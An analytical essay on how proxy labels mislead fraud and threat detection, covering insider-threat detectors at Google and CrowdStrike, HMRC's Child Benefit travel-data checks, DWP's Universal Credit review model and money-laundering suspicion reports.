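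Those precision figures come from *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), which describes CERT as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it to check whether results from another simulation hold in the real world. CERT is also simulated, so the mistake makes a second simulation look like evidence about real companies. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe a better compromise. They insert fictional misuse into the records of real users, so the innocent activity is real.

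### An old complaint and Google's answer to it

Security researchers have long known about the gap between anomalies and attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why academics kept publishing anomaly detectors for computer networks while organisations so rarely used them. They argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks machine learning does well. A learning system is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an attack may resemble none of them, and both false alarms and missed attacks cause serious problems. They used the term *semantic gap* for the difference between reporting that something is unusual and telling an operator what it means.

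Kantchelian and colleagues report that Google has used Facade, an anomaly detector, against insiders since 2018. Facade estimates how likely an employee with a given role, team and history of meetings is to open a particular document, given who else has opened it, rather than checking whether the employee opened unusually many documents. It also discards an unusual event when several people with similar colleagues did something similar, since they probably had a shared business reason. This removes some of the innocent cases that would otherwise get high anomaly scores.

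The reported false alarm rates are very low, at 0.0003% for single events and below 0.01% per employee per day. They need to be low because, as Kantchelian and colleagues calculate, a rate of 0.1% on 10 million daily events would produce 10,000 alerts a day, more than a normal security team could read. A rate of 0.0003% would produce 30 a day.

These figures come from Google, and the test placed simulated attacks among real activity, so the figures are better evidence about false alarms than about how many real insiders Facade misses. The design also depends on rogue employees behaving in ways that are atypical for their role. Facade has become much better at finding unusual access, but that may not help at all in catching an engineer who sells the designs she works on every day, because her access may look normal.

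The old complaint still applies elsewhere. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) reports strong results for a machine-learning detector on a standard benchmark. On a laboratory network, the same detector raised hardly any alerts, and Suricata, a conventional rule-based program, did most of the useful detection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which presents itself as a broader successor to work like Sommer and Paxson's, lists the base-rate fallacy and badly chosen performance measures among the field's recurring errors.

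### Asking investigators what looks bad

A more direct way to address the semantic gap is to add human judgement about what is suspicious. Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe how the security company CrowdStrike does this to detect abuse of its own product. For example, an intruder might steal a customer's login and use it to switch off the software that should have detected the intrusion.

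The system first keeps only the kinds of event that an abuser could exploit, such as creating a new user. It then runs an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest, and discards events that look normal. Drew and colleagues found that malicious events are hard to separate from benign ones by anomaly score alone. They give the example of a rare company VPN (a private network connection), which is unusual but harmless.

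So they asked the company's investigators to rank risk factors from "Somewhat Good" to "Extremely Bad". A suspicious VPN is "Very Bad", and a link to a known attacker in an overlapping security ticket is "Extremely Bad". The worst category present dominates the score for each data source, and repeated factors of the same rank add less and less. The system combines these scores with the anomaly score into a weighted total N, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates the final risk score as

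R = N / (1 + w(1 − A)),

where A is the anomaly score and w is a weight. With w = 1 and N = 0.6, an event with an anomaly score of 0.9 gets a final score of about 0.55, and one with an anomaly score of 0.5 gets 0.4. The anomaly score thus counts three times, once as a filter, once inside N and once in the denominator. An abuser whose activity looks normal enough to fail the filter never reaches the investigators' risk factors.

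Drew and colleagues tested the system on 28 known cases of abuse. It caught about 11 (39%), while the existing rules caught one (4%), and it sent investigators 30% fewer alerts. These numbers are small, and the researchers had tuned the weights on the same data, so a five-month trial on new data is more convincing. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 system alerts they reviewed (13.3%) and 71 of 1,925 alerts from the rules (3.7%), so they read about 8 alerts per confirmed case instead of 27. The rules' most serious alerts had missed 19 of the system's 23 confirmed cases. The trial can't show how much abuse both methods missed.

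The investigators' ranking is also a proxy, though a better kind than rarity because it reflects a judgement about harm. An investigator can mark a rare VPN as harmless, which no formula based only on probability can do. But investigators learn what abuse looks like from the cases they have caught. If one type of abuser has always escaped them, they have had no chance to learn which factors go with it.

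Security tickets raise an event's risk score and also supply some of the labels. Drew and colleagues say that the ranking is completely separate from the labels, but this is true only in the sense that neither was calculated from the other. In the trial, investigators decided which alerts were real after seeing a list of the risk factors behind each one. They also lowered or removed factors that kept appearing in false alarms. This improves the score if they can establish independently what happened. If they partly rely on the factors to decide, the score will increasingly match their judgments, and its measured precision will rise whether or not it finds more abuse.

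A few labels avoid this problem because they come from exercises in which CrowdStrike's own staff abused the product on internal accounts, so they knew which activity was abuse. But these exercises cover only the kinds of abuse the staff thought of. The CERT data has the same limit, because its makers scripted the thefts in it.

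## UK benefit checks: travel gaps and claim errors as signs of fraud

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. The weekly rate is £27.05 for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but a family can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. If the family emigrates in the meantime without telling HMRC, the payments may continue for years.

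In 2025 HMRC tried to find these families by looking for claimants who seemed to have flown out of the country and not flown back. It suspended payments to 23,794 of them, and about 60% turned out to be entitled to the money. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Unlike the security teams in the previous section, HMRC could write to the people it flagged and ask where they lived, but it then had to decide how to treat those who didn't reply.

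### From a missing flight to a stopped payment

The target was claimants who had moved abroad and lost their entitlement. The proxy was travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, that showed an absence of at least 12 weeks. These data come mainly from passenger details that airlines and other carriers collect before travel. The UK does not currently collect border control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the border control data on arrivals.

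An "absence" was therefore usually a record of a planned departure with no matching record of a return. Someone who still lives in the UK may have booked a flight and missed it, or flown out and come home by ferry or train, since the pilot and the first rollout used only flight data. Some records were wrong or belonged to another person. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she was due to fly to Portugal.

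A real absence does not prove fraud either. Some people keep their entitlement while abroad, such as Crown servants posted overseas and some claimants who move to countries that have an agreement with the UK. A family that has lost its entitlement may have forgotten to tell HMRC, which is an error but not fraud.

In the first rollout, a case went through these steps:

1. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which returned those who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more.
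2. HMRC removed people who had died, no longer received Child Benefit, were already under enquiry or worked abroad for the Crown.
3. For the rest, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and sent a letter asking for proof of UK residence within a month. The proof consisted of return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor.
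4. Staff restored payments to claimants who proved their residence. They ended payments to those who failed to prove it and to those who never replied.
5. Claimants who disagreed could ask HMRC to reconsider, and then appeal.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend payments. But staff made these decisions before hearing from the claimant, with little evidence besides the match. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the travel data alone could not determine residence.

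### What changed after the pilot

HMRC ran a pilot between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 of them through simple checks. Experienced staff then checked the rest against the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax. They dropped another 527 people who still seemed to be working in the UK, about 12% of the original matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and later judged 61% of them ineligible.

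Three things changed when the scheme expanded in August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because experienced staff were unavailable and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. The Home Office searched for absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months. HMRC had not planned this last change, and because the rate of matches stayed about the same, it did not notice until after the rollout had begun. Some parents received letters about holidays from three years earlier, and some enquiries concerned children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

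The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing payroll check cannot explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures include the people cleared by payroll records. Without the check, HMRC stopped the payments of 5,327 people whom it could have cleared beforehand. If HMRC had run the same check first, it would have suspended about 18,500 people, and about 49% of them would have been ineligible. The pilot's figure on that basis was 61%. The missing check therefore accounts for a little under half of the fall from 61% to the rollout's actual 38%, and the rest must have another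 cause.

HMRC says this is because it became more lenient. From late October it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also brought back the payroll check in a simplified form, which was less thorough than the original and tended to favour the claimant. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone route probably lowered the standard of evidence. The five-year window may also have contributed, because a missing return flight from 2021 is weaker evidence of where somebody lives now than one from last spring.

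If HMRC is right, the travel data were about as good as in the pilot, and some ineligible claimants persuaded HMRC to restore their payments. If the longer window was the cause, the travel data had become a worse proxy for ineligibility. To test these explanations, HMRC could compare ineligibility among recent and old absences, and could request documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone. Its records may make this difficult. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) said in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, that HMRC could not completely separate claimants cleared by payroll records from those who had supplied evidence.

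### Out from Belfast, home through Dublin

The scheme worked worst in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin Airport. British and Irish citizens can move freely between the UK and Ireland. Suppose a family from Newry, near the border, flies from Belfast to Spain, returns to Dublin and drives home. The Home Office has a record of the flight out but not of the return, because it has no access to data from Dublin Airport, as The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* explains. The family therefore appears to have emigrated to Spain.

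HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland. According to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), 744 of them (90%) were entitled to their payments. The proxy was therefore a poor sign of fraud in this group from the start.

In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested that the pilot had missed the problem because it probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. This explanation is not very convincing. If 90% of those 140 people were also eligible, compared with 46% overall, the gap would have been easy to see in a breakdown by region.

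Still, leaving these cases out would raise the share of ineligible claimants in the first rollout only from about 39% to 40%.

HMRC now excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland. It includes those who travel elsewhere, because their rate of ineligibility was similar to that in the rest of the UK. The family from Newry would apparently still be matched, and would then depend on the payroll check, which does not cover the self-employed, or on answering the letter.

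### Why the public figures disagree

People who followed the scheme in the news could have read that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to 17,000 families, 14,000 families or 8,000 families. The main published figures for the first rollout are these:

| Position at | Published | Eligible | Ineligible | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | January 2026 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, corrected | September 2026 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
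| April 2026 | June 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | September 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The figure of 17,048, or 71%, that Marks gave the Treasury Committee in January was too high. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter he sent in March, attributes the error to cases that HMRC had assessed for risk but never opened. The corrected figures for the same date show about 4,200 fewer eligible claimants and about 4,400 more open cases, so the error had made the scheme look worse than it was.

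The lowest figure, in the National Audit Office's press release, is "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants" whose payments were suspended without warning. This appears to be the 8,829 people in the comparison of outcomes who were found eligible by other means. It leaves out the 5,327 cleared by payroll records, although HMRC had suspended their payments too. A note in the same press release gives the eligible share as 59%, which corresponds to 14,156 people, both groups together. The best current figure is the 14,400 in Marks's September letter, or about 61% of the cases closed.

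Percentages published while many cases were still open misled both sides. In early 2026 The Detail reported that only 4.3% of the families had been claiming incorrectly. The same outlet obtained an internal HMRC report from mid-November that still expected about 64% to be ineligible. The final figure will be about 39%. Eligible families' cases tend to close first, because a mother in Leeds who has just lost her Child Benefit may ring the next day, whereas HMRC has to wait weeks before it can conclude that a family in Canada is not going to reply. Among the cases closed by the end of December, 8% were ineligible, and two months later the figure was 41%.

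### Claimants who never replied

HMRC counted people who never replied as ineligible. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC ended payments to anyone who failed to respond. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that in 5,600 open cases the customer had not responded to letters or calls and so "is deemed to have left the country".

It is less clear how many of the 9,300 ineligible claimants fall into this group, because neither Marks nor the National Audit Office separates them from people whom HMRC found ineligible on the evidence. The timing suggests that most of them could. Between the end of December and the end of February, the number of open cases fell by about 9,500, with roughly 8,600 claimants found ineligible and 900 eligible. About nine-tenths of all ineligibility findings therefore came in those two months, after most of the people who were going to reply had done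 so. However, some of those claimants may have replied with evidence that took a long time to assess.

Failure to answer HMRC's letter is reasonable evidence that a family has left the UK. A family that has emigrated may never see the letter, while a family with two children that is still in the UK has good reason to call, because it loses about £180 every four weeks. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout. Few claimants have later proved HMRC wrong, as the number of ineligible cases fell only from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, after HMRC reconsidered some decisions.

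The pilot gives more cause for concern. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament in November 2025 that 933 of the pilot's 3,656 claimants were eligible, so nearly three-quarters were not. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411 eligible claimants, which means that 478 of the 2,723 people who had at first appeared ineligible, or more than one in six, were later counted as eligible. The Detail reports that around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, which would account for most of this change. Other eligible claimants may still be counted as ineligible, because someone who was too ill to answer the letter, or who gave up partway through its questions, may not appeal either.

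The label "ineligible" therefore depended partly on how hard it was to reply. A longer form will cause more people to give up. If some of them were eligible, HMRC would still record them as ineligible, and the scheme would appear to have found more wrongdoing. HMRC lengthened the form to learn more about claimants who might keep their entitlement under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and there is no sign that it did so to inflate the results. The telephone route probably reduced the number of people recorded as ineligible. The same families with the same travel records could therefore produce quite different rates of ineligibility under the two procedures.

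Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had already shown how badly an agency can go wrong when it treats a discrepancy in data as a debt and leaves the citizen to disprove it. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported no earnings. If she could not explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier, the government could demand money she did not owe. In 2020 it agreed to refund more than A$700 million, and in 2023 a Royal Commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The UK travel data were far better evidence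 than Robodebt's averages, which did not show when a person had worked. But in both schemes, a person who failed to answer could lose money without anyone having established the facts.

### The case for HMRC

HMRC had a real problem and few other ways of finding these claimants. *Child Benefit* (Murray, 2025), another ministerial answer, shows that HMRC's checks ended only 113 awards on grounds of residence in 2020–21 and 3,017 in 2024–25, which included most of the pilot. The first rollout alone has ended about 9,300 awards.

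A match in the travel data also clearly made ineligibility much more likely. The pilot found 2,245 ineligible claimants among 200,000 people chosen at random, or about 1.1%. Among those with a match, 54% were ineligible. The true base rate was probably higher than 1.1%, since the match will have missed some emigrants. Nobody knows how much higher, because HMRC investigated only the matches. The pilot's yield of 61% of enquiries was also higher than the 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks and the roughly 40% for its earlier checks on tax credits.

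HMRC argued that the alternative was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility periodically, which would inconvenience millions of people to find a few thousand. This is a good argument for sending letters to the people with a match, but a much weaker one for stopping their money first. One reason given for immediate suspension in the internal report obtained by The Detail was that it would prompt claimants to get in touch, which it probably did.

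HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,300 for each of around 9,500 ineligible claims. The original plan for the year assumed savings of £128 million from 20,475 ineligible claims, almost the same amount per claim. The estimate is therefore roughly the number of claims found ineligible multiplied by a standard sum, and an eligible family that never replied would add about £6,300 to it. For one child, that is about four and a half years of payments at current rates, so it presumably includes payments that HMRC expected to make far into the future. The scheme would still save money even if the estimate were much too high, since HMRC estimated a return of 14 to 1 from the pilot, compared with the minimum of 3 to 1 that the government usually expects.

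### The 2026 redesign

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a different procedure. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a decision. HMRC has moved the payroll check back to the start of the process. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC drops cases in which the child was born after the absence. Claimants have to send two kinds of evidence instead of four.

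By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks contrasts with 39% in the first rollout. It is too early to draw much from this comparison, because five-sixths of the cases were still open and the first rollout's early results differed greatly from its final ones. If eligible claimants again reply before ineligible ones are timed out, the final ineligible share could be well above half.

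The most valuable change is that an eligible claimant who answers HMRC's letter in time now keeps her payments and loses only an hour or two. In 2025, she lost her payments until HMRC had dealt with her case. This change helps even if the flags are no more precise, so HMRC can tolerate many more false flags than before without doing the same damage.

Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching for emigrants over a longer period. It promises safeguards, such as not opening an enquiry if the absence came before the award. A longer search might find emigrants HMRC has missed, but it could also flag old holidays again, as happened in 2025. It would be sensible for HMRC to first use the results of almost 24,000 enquiries to check how quickly a missing flight becomes less reliable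 as evidence.

### What HMRC counted

During the pilot, HMRC monitored how many claimants the Home Office sent it, the number of suspected frauds, the losses prevented and the percentage of opened cases that were "confirmed fraudulent cases". In the first rollout, it counted compliant and non-compliant claims and losses prevented, but did not directly measure how claimants were treated.

Suppose HMRC mistakenly suspends payments to an eligible family. Until the family proves its case, none of these measures will get worse, so managers can't use them to detect the mistake. If the family never replies, HMRC will count it as a confirmed case and add it to the losses prevented.

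HMRC learned of the problem from phone calls and from complaints passed on by Members of Parliament and journalists. Weekly calls rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 19% by early November. The official count of complaints did not rise, but it covered all of Child Benefit, and the 23,794 claimants were only about 0.3% of the families who receive it. The National Audit Office has since recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside its compliance results.

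A fall in the overall rate of fraud and error in Child Benefit would be a better sign of success. HMRC estimates this rate separately every year, and the estimate cannot improve just because more people fail to return a form. It was 2% of spending in 2025–26, unchanged from the year before, and Marks expects the work on residence to affect it from 2027–28.

### When any error counts as fraud

HMRC's "confirmed fraudulent cases" included people who had simply not told it that they had moved. A machine-learning model can learn the same confusion of error with fraud from its labels. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people with low incomes or no work. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a model to choose claims for its Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check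 whether a claim is correct. The model only selects the claims, and staff decide what happens to each one.

The department describes the purpose as tackling both fraud and incorrect payments, but which of these the model learns to find depends on the label it is trained on. Suppose DWP has reviewed 1,000 claims from people with irregular earnings and found 300 honest mistakes and 20 frauds, and 1,000 claims from people with steady earnings and found 50 honest mistakes and 40 frauds. A model trained to predict any inaccuracy would learn that people with irregular earnings are the greater risk (32% against 9%), while a model trained to predict fraud would learn that people with steady earnings are (4% against 2%). However accurately the first model predicted inaccuracies, it would be a poor fraud detector, because it would send reviewers towards the people whose claims are hardest to fill in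 correctly.

Labelling claims by whether they contain any inaccuracy is reasonable if the aim is to pay people the right amount. An overpayment costs the same whether the claimant lied or misread the form, and it is much easier to establish that a claim was wrong than that the claimant meant to deceive. The label becomes a problem when officials call the resulting score a fraud risk or treat people with high scores as suspects.

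Human reviewers may not correct this. If the model selects claims that are likely to contain inaccuracies, reviewers who look for inaccuracies will find many, and the model will appear to be working. DWP credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion so far by preventing incorrect payments, but that figure does not show how much of the money would have gone to fraudsters.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told IBTimes UK that only 21% of the reviews identify a payment error. It also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. This could happen without any prejudice in the algorithm if, for example, disabled people have more complicated claims and so make more mistakes. It could also happen if officials checked some groups more often in the past and so found more of their errors. Outsiders will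 find it hard to tell which explanation is right, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria secret to stop fraudsters exploiting them.

Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's most senior official, has said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. To judge the model's performance, DWP would need to review a random sample of claims alongside those the model flags, and record honest mistakes separately from fraud in both groups. Separate records are needed because the model could find twice as many errors as random selection but fewer frauds.

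## Money laundering: suspicion reports as the measure of crime

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money files a *suspicious activity report* (called a suspicious transaction report in some countries). Tipping-off rules forbid the bank to tell the customer about the report, and the bank often hears nothing back after filing it. Since nobody knows how much laundering takes place, banks, software developers and governments have come to measure their success partly by these reports.

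### From a transfer to a conviction

When monitoring software raises an alert, an analyst looks for a good explanation. If she finds none, the bank sends a report to the national *financial intelligence unit*, the office that receives such reports, as El Harras and Salahddine describe in *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). The unit sorts through them, investigators take up some, and prosecutors bring the cases they think they can prove. Each step leaves a record of somebody's decision:

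| Record | Who decides | What could raise the number without any more laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Whoever sets the bank's rules | A lower threshold |
| Report | The bank's analyst | A bigger fine for missing something |
| Investigation | The police | More detectives |
| Conviction | Prosecutors and courts | A new priority for prosecutors |

People tend to use each record as a stand-in for the next because the earlier records are available sooner and are more numerous. A bank judges its alerts by whether they lead to reports. *Tide*, a paper on artificial laundering data (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026), cites a false-alarm rate for rule-based monitoring that often exceeds 95%. But a bank can usually calculate such a rate only from its analysts' decisions, so a "false" alarm is one that an analyst closed, and some of those customers may be launderers.

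Governments also use a proxy, at a later stage. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, note that international evaluations often cite the number of reports a country files. Even convictions are only a proxy, since the aim is to reduce laundering and the crimes that produce the money.

### What a model learns from reports

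Court-confirmed cases of laundering would be the ideal training data for a detection model. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) explain in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* that such cases are rare, so developers usually train models to predict suspicion reports instead. The model then learns the habits of the people who write those reports.

Suppose a bank's analysts report most restaurants that deposit a lot of cash but rarely report property companies. A model trained on their reports will give restaurants high scores and property companies low ones. It will also do well when the bank tests it on next month's reports, because the same analysts will have written them. If launderers are using property companies, neither the training nor the test will reveal it.

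Goldar and colleagues studied claims at Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer. A criminal can launder money by insuring a stolen car, reporting it damaged and collecting a payout that looks legitimate. In data from 2020 to 2025, Fremtind refused 148 claims and also reported the customers for suspected laundering. It concluded that another 1,582 claims were fraudulent, and closed 1,800 fraud investigations for lack of evidence. The researchers treated about 2.5 million uninvestigated claims as legitimate.

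They trained one model to detect only the laundering cases and another to detect any claim from the three suspicious groups. For each model, they measured the share of reported laundering cases that appeared in the top 2%, 4% and 6% of scores, then averaged the three shares, giving the middle one double weight. The laundering-only model averaged 53%, and the second model, which also used the fraud labels, averaged 65%. Random selection would average 4%.

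The gain from fraud labels is less certain than these averages suggest. Each of the four test periods contained only 29 laundering cases, and the gain ranged from 26 percentage points in one period to 1 point in the last. For that last period, the laundering-only model had 119 cases to learn from, so fraud labels may help mainly when laundering labels are scarce.

Most flagged claims would also not involve laundering. The last period contained about 172,000 claims, so a team reviewing the top 4% would read nearly 6,900 of them and find roughly 19 laundering cases, or one in about 350. Some of the other flagged claims would be ordinary fraud, which the insurer also wants to find.

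The evidence behind the 148 labels varies greatly, but the training data gives the same label to strong and weak cases. One case concerns a damaged sports car worth about $80,000, with an altered chassis number and electronics that matched a stolen vehicle. Another concerns a television worth about $2,000. The customer's order confirmation looked doctored, but the shop said the purchase was genuine and that a company linked to him had made it. He could not document how the television had passed from the company to him, so Fremtind reported him, as insurers must when any suspicion remains after their own investigation. His position was much like that of a family that failed to satisfy HMRC.

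As far as the public record shows, no court has confirmed any of the 148. Goldar and colleagues searched Norway's database of court decisions in February 2026 and found no prosecution of a Fremtind customer for laundering. The search would have missed rulings that did not name the insurer, and some cases may not have reached court yet.

Goldar and colleagues would rather help insurers stop suspicious payouts than produce more suspicion reports. An insurer is not allowed to refuse a claim merely because it suspects laundering, but it may refuse if it also suspects fraud. A refusal at least stops a payment, whereas a report may go unread. But the insurer decides whom to refuse and keeps the money, so the number of refusals cannot show that it refused the right people.

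### Why banks cry wolf

When banks file suspicion reports mainly to protect themselves, the reports become less informative, both to the police and as labels. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) gives a formal explanation of this *defensive reporting*.

In his model, a bank monitors transfers and forms an impression of each one, but cannot convey everything it knows in a short report. The government sees only whether the bank reported a transfer, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but does not punish false reports. Nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious a transfer looked, so the bank cannot defend itself by showing that its decision was reasonable.

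Suppose there are 100,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are laundering, and the bank's impression is right 90% of the time. Then 900 of the laundering transfers look suspicious, and so do 9,900 of the innocent ones. The government chooses the probability I with which an investigation will uncover the truth, at a cost of kI². Its best choice is

I = qB / 2k,

where q is the probability that the transfer is laundering and B is the benefit of prosecuting it. With B at £100,000 and k at about £8,300, I is simply 6q.

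| | Bank reports only suspicious transfers | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10,800 | 100,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 1 in 12 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of uncovering a reported case | 50% | 6% |
| Laundering cases uncovered | 451 | 60 |

When the bank reports every transfer, the government uncovers the same number of cases as it would with no reports, because either way it cannot tell which transfers are more suspicious. The number of uncovered cases falls from 451 to 60 partly because the government spends less on investigations once they are less likely to succeed. If it kept spending the same amount, it would still uncover only about 164 cases.

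A bank may report a transfer that it believes is innocent because it compares the cost of filing, c, with the fine, F, that it can expect if it stays silent. It files a report if

qIF > c.

In the example, a transfer that looks innocent has about a 0.11% chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has about a 0.67% chance of discovering it without a report. If filing a report costs £50, the bank will report even these transfers once the fine exceeds about £6.6 million. If monitoring costs £1 per transfer, careful monitoring is worthwhile for the bank only when the fine is at least about £106,000. With a fine between these two amounts, the bank reports only the transfers it finds suspicious.

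No real bank reports every transfer. The example jumps to that extreme because the bank's impression of a transfer has only two possible values. With finer gradations, a rising fine would presumably lower the threshold for reporting gradually. The model also leaves out launderers who adapt, but it explains well how reports can lose their value even if every bank is honest and competent.

Even the selective bank's reports would make poor labels for money laundering. A model that matched them perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for predicting reports, but eleven of every twelve transfers it flagged would be innocent.

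### Lower fines and a fee for reporting

Takáts's most direct remedy is to lower the fines, though not to zero. He argues that the usual case for harsh penalties does not apply, because the banks in his model are informants rather than criminals. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. A needless report makes all the others less useful, and at present that harm does not fall on the bank that files it. In the example, a £50 fee would double the cost of filing. The fine at which blanket reporting begins would therefore also double, to about £13 million.

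His least intuitive conclusion is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will put more effort into investigating a more harmful crime, so a bank that misses one already runs a greater risk of being fined. If the benefit of a prosecution rose by half, the fine at which blanket reporting begins would fall from £6.6 million to about £4.4 million. By this argument, the United States was wrong to increase fines under the Patriot Act of 2001.

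The model also implies that using software to make reports cheaper to file would lead to more defensive reports, unless the government also lowered the fines or charged a fee. Takáts cites an official US estimate that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a report. If software cut the cost of filing from £50 to £5, blanket reporting would begin at a fine of about £660,000.

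Another possible fix would be to let banks state in each report how strong their suspicion is, since the dilution depends on the government seeing only a yes or a no. This might work if banks could trust the government not to punish them for giving a real launderer a low suspicion rating.

### More reports and more convictions

Takáts found that the American evidence was consistent with his model. Over about a decade, fines and reports rose, prosecutions fell, and estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. But evidence from one country cannot rule out other causes, such as prosecutors shifting their attention elsewhere.

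Jensen and colleagues compared 28 EU countries, including the UK. They took the number of reports from 2006 to 2014 from Europol, the EU's police agency, and laundering convictions up to 2016 from a European collection of crime statistics. They then fitted versions of

log(convictions) = a + b log(reports),

with both quantities per 100,000 people and convictions measured one to five years after the reports. If b were 1, twice as many reports would go with twice as many convictions. The simplest versions give these results for convictions one year later:

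| Comparison | b | Convictions when reports double |
|---|---|---|
| All countries and years together | 0.47 | 39% higher |
| Changes within each country | 0.71 | 64% higher |
| Changes within each country, allowing for a common time trend | 0.16 | 12% higher, statistically indistinguishable from no change |

The association shrinks because reports and convictions were both rising. Reports per head grew by almost 240% on average between 2006 and 2014, and in the fitted trend, convictions grow by about 20% a year even if reports stay constant. Jensen and colleagues speculate that political pressure led banks to report more and, separately, led prosecutors to bring more cases.

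The estimate of 0.16 is too imprecise to show whether extra reports lead to more convictions. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.47, so the data are compatible with anything from a 10% fall in convictions to a 39% rise when reports double. Conviction figures exist for only 179 of the 308 country-year combinations, and countries differ in what they count as a report. The common trend may also include improvements in how the authorities use reports, and removing it would then remove part of the benefit. A value of b below 1 doesn't prove that banks file too many unwarranted reports, because courts that can hear only so many cases would produce the same pattern.

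Researchers in Italy can study individual banks, and their results differ. According to Jensen and colleagues, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues concluded that Italian bankers probably file too many reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Other Italian work suggests that some banks substantially under-report their riskiest transactions. These findings are compatible, since a bank could report too many ordinary customers and too few valuable ones, and the total number of reports would not reveal either mistake.

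### The UK's 470,000 reports

UK businesses filed more than 470,000 reports in a year (Willkie, *UK Law Commission looks to improve AML enforcement*, 2019), and the number had doubled in ten years (6KBW, *Suspicious Activity Reports*). The government had asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, to review the system. The Commission found that 15% of the reports it sampled did not meet the legal threshold of suspicion (Mayer Brown, 2019).

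Mayer Brown extrapolates the 15% to 4,121 reports, which implies a total of about 27,500 rather than 470,000. The sample therefore seems to cover only one kind of report, probably those in which a business asks for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The 15% also concerns only whether the reporter had grounds for suspicion, and a report with such grounds can still be of no use to the police.

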